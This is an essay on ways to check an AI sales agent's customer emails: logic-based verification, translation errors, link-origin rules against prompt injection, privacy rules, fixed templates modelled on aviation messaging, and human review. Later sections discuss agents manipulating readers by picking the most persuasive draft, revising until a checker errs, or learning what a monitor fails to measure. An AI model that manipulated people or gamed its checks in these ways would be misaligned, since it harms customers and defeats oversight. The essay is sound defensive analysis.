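Amazon's system approved few bad answers but also withheld approval from most of the good ones. Withholding good answers does not lower soundness, so a program that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. The score also depends on how common bad answers are. If 50 of the agent's 1,000 emails misstate the returns policy, sending every email unchecked would score 95 per cent, because 950 of the decisions to send would be right. At the rates in the table, Amazon's system would release about one of the 50 bad emails and 142 of the 950 good ones. The language-model judge would release about four bad emails and more than 520 good ones.

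An and colleagues defend this trade-off for banks and hospitals, where a wrong approval can do serious damage and staff can review what the system holds back. This is reasonable if the firm has the staff, but a supplier that sends routine emails would probably prefer the judge.

None of these figures comes from an independent test. Amazon's researchers ran all the methods, including their competitors', on a dataset they have not published. They made most of the bad answers by mechanically altering good ones, for example by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real mistakes may look different.

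The system does better when people correct the translated policy. After several hours spent correcting the translation of an airline's refund rules, the system approved 45.5 per cent of correct answers, up from 25 per cent, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test contained only 18 incorrect answers, so the system could have a true rate of wrong approvals as high as 15 per cent and still have approved none of them.

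Another experiment suggests that a strict check is useful when an agent can try again. An and colleagues let a language model rewrite its answers up to ten times using each checker's feedback. The source documents contained no answer to 14 of the questions. Amazon's system eventually approved one of these 14 answers, a panel of three language-model judges approved nine, and three less strict checkers approved all 14. An agent that revises an email until it passes may therefore succeed because the checker made a mistake, even though the email is still wrong.

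### Errors in translation

The solver's reasoning is the most reliable part of a logic-based check. The main remaining risk is in translating the rulebook, which happens once, and each email. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that accuracy depends on how well the wording translates into the policy's variables, and that a "valid" result covers only what those variables capture. In its example, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The system might return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. For this reason, AWS announced tools that help customers improve their policies in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

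A wrong translation often produces no error message. Suppose the supplier's rule gives free delivery on orders over £500, and the model writes "less than" instead of "more than". The formula is still well formed, so the solver will reason correctly from the wrong rule. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that differ in meaning from a reference version but lead the solver to the same verdict. Of the 950 language-model translations in their main test, 260 were of this kind. They proved that a score based only on the solver's verdict cannot distinguish these from faithful translations, just as a text-only check cannot distinguish two copies of one email.

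It is much easier to check a translation when reading it together with the original problem. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to check translations this way. Given one faithful and one faulty translation, it ranked the faithful one higher about 96 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for a method that takes a vote among five samples. However, the check then depends on another language model, which makes errors of its own.

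Amazon's product instead has three models translate each claim and, by default, requires all three to agree. In the main test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Agreement is good evidence against random errors, but weaker evidence against a misreading that all three models share.

Sometimes a sentence has several reasonable translations. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) give the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which could require a cryptographic certificate from both sides or any valid credential, such as a password-like key. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe result in five of the 20 cases that experts judged. Their method orders the candidate translations from strict to loose and uses a language model to determine, one step at a time, how far the rule can be loosened.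 It gave safe results in all 20 cases, though they found at least three unsafe results among 152 further statements.

Acar and Goldweber observe that a rule a program enforces doesn't have to match the intended meaning exactly, as long as it allows only what its author would allow. If "a manager must approve discounts" might mean the sales manager or any manager, the supplier can require the sales manager's approval. The program will then hold some legitimate emails, but it won't release any that the supplier meant to forbid.

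### Which Maria?

To check "Maria has approved the discount", a program has to find the name, decide whom it refers to, and check a record to see whether that person approved the discount. Language models are good at finding names, but deciding whom a name refers to is harder if, say, the supplier employs both Maria Ortiz, the head of sales, and Maria Lind, a trainee.

Starting from the record is better than starting from the name. The program looks up the approval for Sam's quote and reads the attached staff number. It then compares both the person's name and her role, since a trainee's approval doesn't count.

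A program that searches by name can mistake one person for another. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes Miller, an adviser to President Trump, as the architect of controversial immigration policies. A careless method shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim would be counted as supported. In their test, 7.9 per cent of Claimify's claims had evidence that supported the short version of the claim but not the full one. A supplier that can look people up by staff or customer number largely avoids this problem, which is an advantage over someone who checks claims against the web.

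Amounts and dates are easier to check because code can compare them, but it first has to convert them to a common form. "£3,200" may or may not include tax, and "9/10" means 9 October in Britain and September 10 in the United States. For links, the code has to check the destination, because a link can display one address and lead to another.

Where the agent got a link also matters. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine that summarises each tool call in a fixed set of records and tests these against rules. One rule covers links in the body of a Slack message. Code determines whether the message contains links and whether each one comes from the user's request or from trusted output of an earlier tool call. If any link comes from neither, the engine blocks the message under one version of the rules and asks for approval under another.

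ActGov's rule is more permissive than NOMOS's condition, which detects any link the user never mentioned. The agent could send Sam a link to his quote that the quoting tool had just returned, but not one it had copied from a stranger's email or made up. The rule covers only the link's origin, so a trusted link can still lead to last year's price list.

No attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models on the half of AgentDojo that Zhang and colleagues kept for testing. Without a defence, 3 to 7 per cent of attacks succeeded. ActGov also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 4 to 14 percentage points. The AgentDojo rules transferred badly to a different set of tasks, of which the agent completed 10 per cent with the rules and 77 per cent with no defence. These results cover all of ActGov's rules together, so they don't show how much the link rule contributes.

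### Whether this reader may see a name

A program can also search an email for personal data. Code can recognise some types by their form, such as payment card numbers, which have a fixed range of lengths and a final digit that it can check against the others. Names, health details and family matters have no such form, so a language model has to find them.

Finding personal data doesn't settle whether the agent may send it. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy requires that information flow in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stay secret. Whether a flow fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but would be appalled if he sent them to her employer.

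Suppose the agent writes, "Priya Shah's P40 broke down on Monday, and she needs a replacement by Thursday." Sending this to the engineer who will visit her is a normal part of the job. Sending it to Sam, who competes with her for contracts, harms her and might help him. A name detector gives the same result for both emails. If the supplier blocks all names, the engineer won't know whom to visit, and Sam's own email can't mention Maria.

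Of the five things, the body usually shows whom the information is about and what type it is, and the tool call shows who receives it. But the program also needs to establish how the recipient is connected to that person and on what terms the supplier got the information. It can find part of this in the supplier's systems. If each personal detail matches a customer account, a rule can require that details from an account go only to that customer and the staff who handle the order.

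ActGov has a narrow rule of this kind. Code looks for text that resembles a password or similar credential, and the rule blocks the agent from submitting it to websites outside a trusted set. This is manageable because the supplier can list the websites that should receive a password. It would be much harder to list everyone who may learn that Priya Shah's machine has broken down.

### An email that passes every check

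Suppose two P40s are in stock and 500 more arrive tomorrow. Maria Ortiz has approved Sam's discount until the end of the month. The agent writes:

> Hi Sam, two P40s are in stock. If you order today, you will get the discount Maria approved. The firm next door to you bought one last week, after its old machine failed an inspection.

Every claim in the email matches a record, the names refer to the right people, and there are no links, card numbers or customers' names other than Sam's. But the email omits tomorrow's delivery and implies that the discount ends today. Its mention of the failed inspection puts pressure on Sam to order at once, and it discloses another customer's trouble. A rule that traces details to customer accounts would catch the disclosure only if the program could identify the firm from its location.

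A logic-based check would also pass the sentence about the discount. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) explain how this happens in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. If Sam gets the discount whenever he orders this month, it follows logically that he gets it if he orders today. But people routinely hear "if you order today" as "only if you order today", so Sam will probably infer something false from this valid conclusion.

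Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists what readers are likely to infer from each claim, and the program checks those inferences too. For Sam's email, the list should include "the discount ends today", which the approval record contradicts. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that the model may list irrelevant inferences, which would delay good emails. Claim expansion also catches only false inferences, so the mention of the neighbour's failed inspection would still pass the check.

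## Fixing the wording or telling the check about the reader

The email about the neighbour's failed inspection passes because every check compares its words with records, and no record covers what Sam will infer or how the news will affect him. The supplier could limit the agent to fixed sentences that people can examine in advance, or give the check more information about Sam. Both are among the four changes that could make a guarantee possible.

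### Fixed messages in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers and pilots can send each other text as well as talk by radio. The system is Controller Pilot Data Link Communications, or CPDLC, and it offers a standard set of messages with slots for values such as a time, a position or an altitude. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the messages and their permitted replies in two sets of rules, the FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* and, for flights over the ocean, the FAA's *Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)*. Here are some of the messages a controller can send:

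| Message | Purpose | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| AT (time) EXPECT CLIMB TO (altitude) | Tells the crew that an instruction to climb is likely | ROGER |
| AT (time) CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN (altitude) | Instructs the crew to start climbing at that time | WILCO or UNABLE |
| CLIMB TO REACH (altitude) BY (time) | Instructs the crew to finish climbing before that time | WILCO or UNABLE |
| Free text | Covers anything the standard messages do not | ROGER |

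The word "EXPECT" marks a message as a forecast and not an instruction, whereas a reader of "we will ship by Friday" has to work out which is meant. The reply ROGER means only that the message has arrived, while WILCO means that the pilot has understood the instruction and will comply.

The FAA forbids controllers to put control instructions in free text, and ROGER is the only correct reply a pilot can give to it. A controller who typed an instruction in his own words would therefore get no proper commitment to follow it. *CPDLC Free Text Messages* (2019), a working paper that the air traffic company ATNS presented at a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, advises controllers and pilots to keep free text to a minimum because readers may misinterpret it, and to use it only when no standard message fits. ATNS expected its own controllers to need less free text because its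 new system has more standard messages than the old one.

Even a standard message is not suitable for every aircraft. The FAA does not let controllers use CPDLC to clear an aircraft out of a holding pattern, or to change its speed on a route with published speed restrictions. Urgent instructions should go by voice where possible because, according to the ICAO paper, a spoken reply usually takes a few seconds and a text reply can take several minutes. A controller therefore has to know the aircraft's situation before choosing even a carefully written message.

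### How pilots misread them

Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019), in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, studied instructions that tell a crew to start climbing or descending at a later time or place, or to finish by a set time or place. They used safety reports, messages from US oceanic airspace between 2014 and 2017, and records of aircraft that had strayed from their assigned altitude.

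Crews had particular trouble when a controller sent an "AT" message and a "BY" message in the same transmission, such as "AT 1205 CLIMB TO 38,000 feet" followed by "CLIMB TO REACH 38,000 feet BY 1220". They should have waited until 12:05, but some climbed at once. An earlier study by Kraft, which Lennertz and colleagues summarise, found that this combination led to more errors than the "BY" message alone, and that crews were especially likely to climb early when the instruction came as text rather than by voice. Judging by the safety reports, pilots overlook the first instruction and act on the second because they see "BY" messages much more often than "AT" messages.

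Each message is clear on its own, and the crews are trained professionals who work with a small vocabulary, but they still misread the combination because of what they were used to seeing. People who approve a supplier's sentences could easily miss a problem like this if they read them one at a time.

A familiar phrase can also mean something other than what the reader expects. An FAA notice warns pilots that the standard message "CLEARED" followed by a route gives them a new route and does not mean "cleared as filed". ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin (OESB)* warns that when a controller answers a request with "STANDBY", the crew's own request may appear on the same screen and be misread. It also advises each pilot to confirm a climb or descent independently and to cross-check with the other before acting.

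The oceanic rules partly guard against early climbs. The FAA notes that a controller would put "MAINTAIN" and the present altitude before an instruction to climb at a later time. This doesn't always work. In a case from OPSGROUP's *Oceanic Errors in the North Atlantic/NAT Region*, a controller sent a crew a message at about 11:33 telling them to maintain 37,000 feet, climb to 38,000 at 12:05, and report when they left 37,000. The crew climbed early, but they reported leaving 37,000 feet, so the controller caught the error.

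A supplier could copy that last precaution by emailing Sam to ask for his machine's serial number before he orders. His answer may reveal that he needs a different model. When controllers are unsure whether a crew received a clearance, the FAA also requires them to keep the airspace for it protected until the crew responds. The supplier can likewise keep a unit reserved until Sam answers.

Fixed wording also lets researchers count misreadings. Thousands of crews receive the same few messages, so researchers can find out which combination crews misread, and a regulator can change it for everyone. An agent that writes a new email to each customer gives its supplier no such record. Lennertz and colleagues report that altitude errors have become less common over time, but the share involving these delayed instructions has stayed about the same. They recommend that controllers use such instructions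 less.

### The email to Sam as a template

A supplier could replace the email about the last two units with a template like this:

```
Hello {customer}.
{model}: {stock} in stock at {time}.
Next delivery: {delivery_date}, {delivery_quantity} units.
Price in quote {quote}: {price}, until {price_end}.
If you order by {cutoff}, your unit will leave our warehouse
by {dispatch_date}.
Our records show that you own machine {machine}. Please tell us
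if that is wrong before you order.
```

Each slot has a type. The stock level must be a whole number, the price an amount of money, and the dates real dates. The agent chooses the template, the customer and the quote, and code fills every other slot from the supplier's records. A schema check now covers almost everything, because the email no longer has a free-text body.

The template also fixes several faults that the claim checks missed. It drops the word "only". If 500 units arrive tomorrow, the email has to include them. Sam can also see that the discount lasts until the end of the month. The template replaces "ship" with "leave our warehouse", so he is less likely to expect the machine at his door on Friday. And because the person who wrote the template had to think about deliveries only once, nobody has to check whether each email leaves them out.

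The drawback is that the agent can no longer answer "Will the P40 run off my generator?" It has to pass that question to a person or wait for someone to write another template. A larger set of templates should leave fewer such questions, much as ATNS expected its larger message set to reduce the need for free text, but it also gives the agent more templates to choose from.

### Counting the agent's choices

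One can measure that freedom in bits. A choice between two options is one bit, and a choice among *n* options is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. With 50 templates and 100 possible slot values for each, the agent can send 50 × 100 = 5,000 different messages:

log<sub>2</sub> 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits

Suppose instead that an agent writes a 21-word email freely, with two acceptable options for each word. That allows 2<sup>21</sup>, or about 2.1 million, different emails. A few people could read all 50 templates in a morning and let code check the values, but they could not read two million emails.

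An agent that sends Sam one templated message a week makes a total of about 640 bits of choices over a year.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a one-bit limit because a very capable AI system could hide something harmful in a solution that looks correct. Under that limit, the system can only give the one provably correct answer or decline.

Ordinary emails have no unique correct wording, but a supplier can set one by rule. If a customer asks about stock, the rule selects the stock template, and the records determine every value. The agent then decides only whether to send the email. The supplier also has to fix the timing, because an agent that may send the email in any of the week's forty working hours, or not at all, has 41 options (about 5.4 bits).

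Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the choice, roughly the number of bits the system can convey by choosing one solution over another. Three equally good wordings would allow about 1.6 bits. But setting the limit requires knowing how many bits from a hostile system are safe for a reader, and as the reply to her post concedes, nobody knows that.

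The number of bits per reader also doesn't measure the agent's choice of recipients. Suppose the agent may send the stock template to any 100 of the supplier's 1,000 customers. Each customer learns at most one bit from whether the agent wrote to him, but the agent could pick the 100 who panic most easily about shortages. Requiring the agent to send the template to everyone who asked about the P40, and to nobody else, would remove this choice.

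### When an approved sentence reaches the wrong reader

Another template is "Your credit limit with us is now £10,000." It is true, leaves out nothing obvious and doesn't press anyone to act. It is good news for a growing firm. But another customer, who is close to insolvency and has been trying not to borrow, reads it, buys a machine on credit and loses his business a few months sooner. An approver could read the sentence carefully and find no reason to reject it.

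A supplier could remove the template, which would deprive the growing firm of it. Or the supplier could find out which customers are in trouble, but then the check would no longer rely on the text alone. The FAA's rules do both, fixing the wording and restricting when a controller may use it.

### What a check would need to know

A check needs several kinds of context to judge a message to Sam well, and some are much more intrusive to collect than others.

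| What the check needs | Where it could come from | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What has passed between Sam and the supplier | The email thread and his order history | Small if the check sees only what the agent has read, larger if it searches everyone's mail |
| His situation, such as which machine he owns | Sam himself, or service records | Small if he answers a question, larger if the supplier buys data about him |
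| The sender's authority | The approvals system and the staff directory | Small, since the records mostly concern the supplier's own staff |
| What he is likely to do next | His past behaviour and that of similar customers | Large, because the supplier has to keep a profile of how he reacts |

The easiest improvement is to give the check everything the agent read before it wrote the email. This requires no new data about Sam. Without this change, the agent has an old email showing that he is nervous about shortages, but the program meant to protect him does not.

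Asking Sam is often better than guessing. If the supplier asks "What will you use it for?", Sam can control what the supplier learns and see why the supplier wants to know.

The profile in the last row is more troubling, because a note that Sam panics about shortages would help an agent sell to him. The supplier can keep such notes where only the check can read them and have the check return only "pass" or "block". Some information will still leak, up to one bit per verdict, so an agent that submits ten drafts could learn up to ten bits about the profile. The evidence on tailored messages suggests this would help the agent only a little on average, though it might help a lot with a few customers.

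### A language model that sees the thread

The simplest way to use context is to give a language model the draft, the thread and the relevant records, and ask whether the email would mislead or harm Sam. This requires one more model call per email.

The extra information can change verdicts, as it did for the advice in *Safe for Whom?*, but it is less clear how often the new verdict is right. Context did not reliably help older classifiers of toxic comments. A long thread can also distract a current model, and it may contain text that an outsider wrote to fool the check.

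It is therefore safer to ask narrow questions and attach only the material each one needs. A checker can answer "Does this email suggest that stock will run out, and does the delivery schedule agree?" from two documents, but answering "Would this harm Sam?" takes an unknown number, and the answer is hard to verify afterwards. However, a checker limited to narrow questions will miss things nobody would have thought to ask about, such as the email's mention of a neighbour's failed inspection.

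### Simulated readers

A language model can also simulate Sam. Given the draft and what the supplier knows about him, it predicts what he would believe after reading it. Abdulhai and colleagues use this method, and their measure of how far the simulated listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception.

That is encouraging, but the people in that study rated conversations they weren't part of. The supplier wants to know whether the simulation matches what customers come to believe. To find out, the supplier could phone 100 of them after an email and ask when they think more units will arrive.

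Suppose 20 of the 100 customers wrongly think no delivery is coming. The simulation predicts this mistake for 12 of them, and also for eight customers who didn't make it. It is right about 84 of the 100 customers but misses eight of the 20 the supplier wanted to protect. A simulation that predicted no mistakes would be right about 80 customers and miss all 20.

The simulation will probably be least accurate for unusual customers, because it has to fill gaps in the supplier's knowledge with what people typically think. It is better for finding sentences that mislead most readers than for predicting how a particular reader will interpret them.

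### Trials on a sample of readers

Real readers give better evidence, as long as enough of them receive the same message. If a supplier sends a new template to 300 customers and none is harmed, the rate of harm is probably below 1 per cent, because a higher rate would have harmed someone about 95 times in 100. This doesn't meet the strict rule for a guarantee, but it is far more than anyone could learn from the wording.

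Comparing two versions takes more people. If 5 per cent of customers return the machine after one version and 10 per cent after the other, the supplier needs about 430 customers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual test, and a small firm may not have that many.

A trial also helps little with an email the agent wrote only for Sam, because the sample is one person and he has already read it. Templates make trials possible, just as the standard messages let researchers count pilots' mistakes. In a trial, some customers must receive the worse version before anyone knows it is worse, so the supplier should start with messages whose effects it can reverse.

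Ammann's post describes a related engineering design in which an advanced controller runs a machine while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The design requires proof only that the cautious controller could still bring the machine back to safety, not that everything the advanced one does is safe. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches controllers if the two diverge.

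A supplier could let its agent write freely where a mistake is recoverable and use templates everywhere else. If Sam can cancel his order for thirty days, the supplier can repair most of the damage from a hurried purchase, but it cannot take back the news about his neighbour. A monitor would track cancellations, returns and complaints, and switch the agent to templates if they rose above the expected rate. This is practical, but it reduces harm only for later customers, not for the first few. Some harm also produces no complaint, for example when a customer never learns about the cheaper offer.

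### Approval by someone who knows Sam

A salesperson who has dealt with Sam for ten years knows which machine he owns, what he can afford and which firm is next door. She could stop the email about the failed inspection in a few seconds, without anyone writing a rule about neighbours. A temporary worker who has never heard of Sam would be in nearly the same position as a text-only check, even though he is human.

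Her time is the main limit. At thirty seconds per email, 300 emails take two and a half hours. The more emails she finds are fine, the more tempted she will be to approve the next one without reading it, so the supplier should measure how often she does this. The supplier can do this by adding drafts with known faults to her queue and blocking them from being sent even if she approves them.

If she stops 14 of 20 such drafts, the best estimate is that she catches 70 per cent of faults, but with only 20 drafts her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46 and 88 per cent. The planted faults should also resemble the ones that matter. A wrong postcode tests her attention but not whether she uses what she knows about a customer. A draft that offers the wrong model to a customer she knows would test that.

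A supplier can save her time for the emails that need it. Code and narrow questions can check prices, dates and stock, and templates can handle routine notices. She would then read the few freely written messages to customers whose circumstances matter. If her pay depends on sales, someone else should read the messages that press a customer to buy.

### Is manipulation as hard to recognise as to write?

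In an online discussion about future AI assistants that screen their users' messages, one participant argued that people overestimate the risk that all of these checks will fail once agents become much better at influencing people. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. An attacker that generates many drafts and picks the one it expects to influence the reader most has to predict the effect of each draft. A defender with the same ability can make the same prediction about the draft that arrives.

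He also gave a more formal version. Let *X* be the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection, and suppose that person's assistant keeps a best estimate of *X*. If the assistant has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't choose a message that moves this estimate in a direction the attacker can predict. For example, suppose the assistant estimates a 30 per cent chance that Sam would want the P40 after careful thought. If it could predict that a sales email would raise this estimate to 50 per cent, the estimate should already have been 50 per cent. The email may still sway Sam, but the assistant can predict that too and treat his new enthusiasm as weaker evidence of what he would want after careful thought.

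Much of the argument depends on the condition that the defender knows what the attacker knows. If the agent has read Sam's old emails and the check sees only the new one, the check will miss the manipulation even if it is as clever as the agent. The argument therefore supports showing the check everything the agent has read, and gives no support to text-only checks.

Another participant doubted that a defender could tell a long campaign of persuasion from an ordinary conversation. He was thinking of moral discussions, where an attacker might lead someone to a false conclusion through steps that neither the person nor their assistant can recognise as mistakes. The objection is serious there because there may be no agreed way to tell good moral reasoning from bad. It matters less for Sam, because he and the supplier can look up whether the P40 fits his machine.

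The argument's proponent acknowledged one gap. The defender sees only the draft that was sent, not the attacker's other drafts, and any single draft could have been an innocent choice. The proponent expected the defender to notice after a few messages that the errors always favoured the same conclusion.

We can estimate how many messages that takes. Suppose how strongly honest drafts push Sam to buy follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that always sends the strongest of ten drafts will average about 1.54. About 6 per cent of honest emails push at least that hard, so one email is weak evidence. But an average of 1.54 over four emails is about three standard errors above zero, which an honest agent would reach only about once in a thousand times.

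A more patient agent is harder to catch. If it sends the stronger of two drafts, it averages only 0.56, and the check needs about thirty emails to be equally sure, though the agent also gains less from each email. The agent could also spread the pressure over many customers, so the check should look for a pattern across all their threads, not only Sam's. These calculations assume that the check can accurately measure how hard each email pushes, which is the ability in dispute. If its measurements are noisy, it will need more emails. If the agent has learned what the check fails to measure, more emails may not help.

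The doubter also considered a filter that compares each message with what its sender would naturally write and flags anything unusual. He saw a danger that people would start to avoid opinions their friends' filters would flag. If such a filter screened a supplier's emails, it would tend to hold back the rare one that matters most, such as a warning that a part has failed. The other participant preferred to judge a message by its likely effect on the reader. This seems right, although the check would need more information about the reader.

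The persuasion experiments relate only indirectly to the argument. The people who talked to the models were poor at noticing false claims, and a judge as skilled as the models would also struggle without access to the facts. The researchers who used a model to search for manipulative cues did not test whether it could write manipulation that it would fail to recognise.

A direct test would be easy to run. One copy of a model writes 200 emails to invented customers, with a file of past correspondence for each, and is told to manipulate the customer in half of them. A second copy tries to pick out the manipulative emails, first from the text alone and then with the files as well. If the argument is right, the second copy should do much better with the files, and a weaker model given the same files should do worse than the second copy. The second copy's job is also easier in one respect, because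 it assesses only one email at a time, while a writer that picks the best of ten drafts has to assess all ten.
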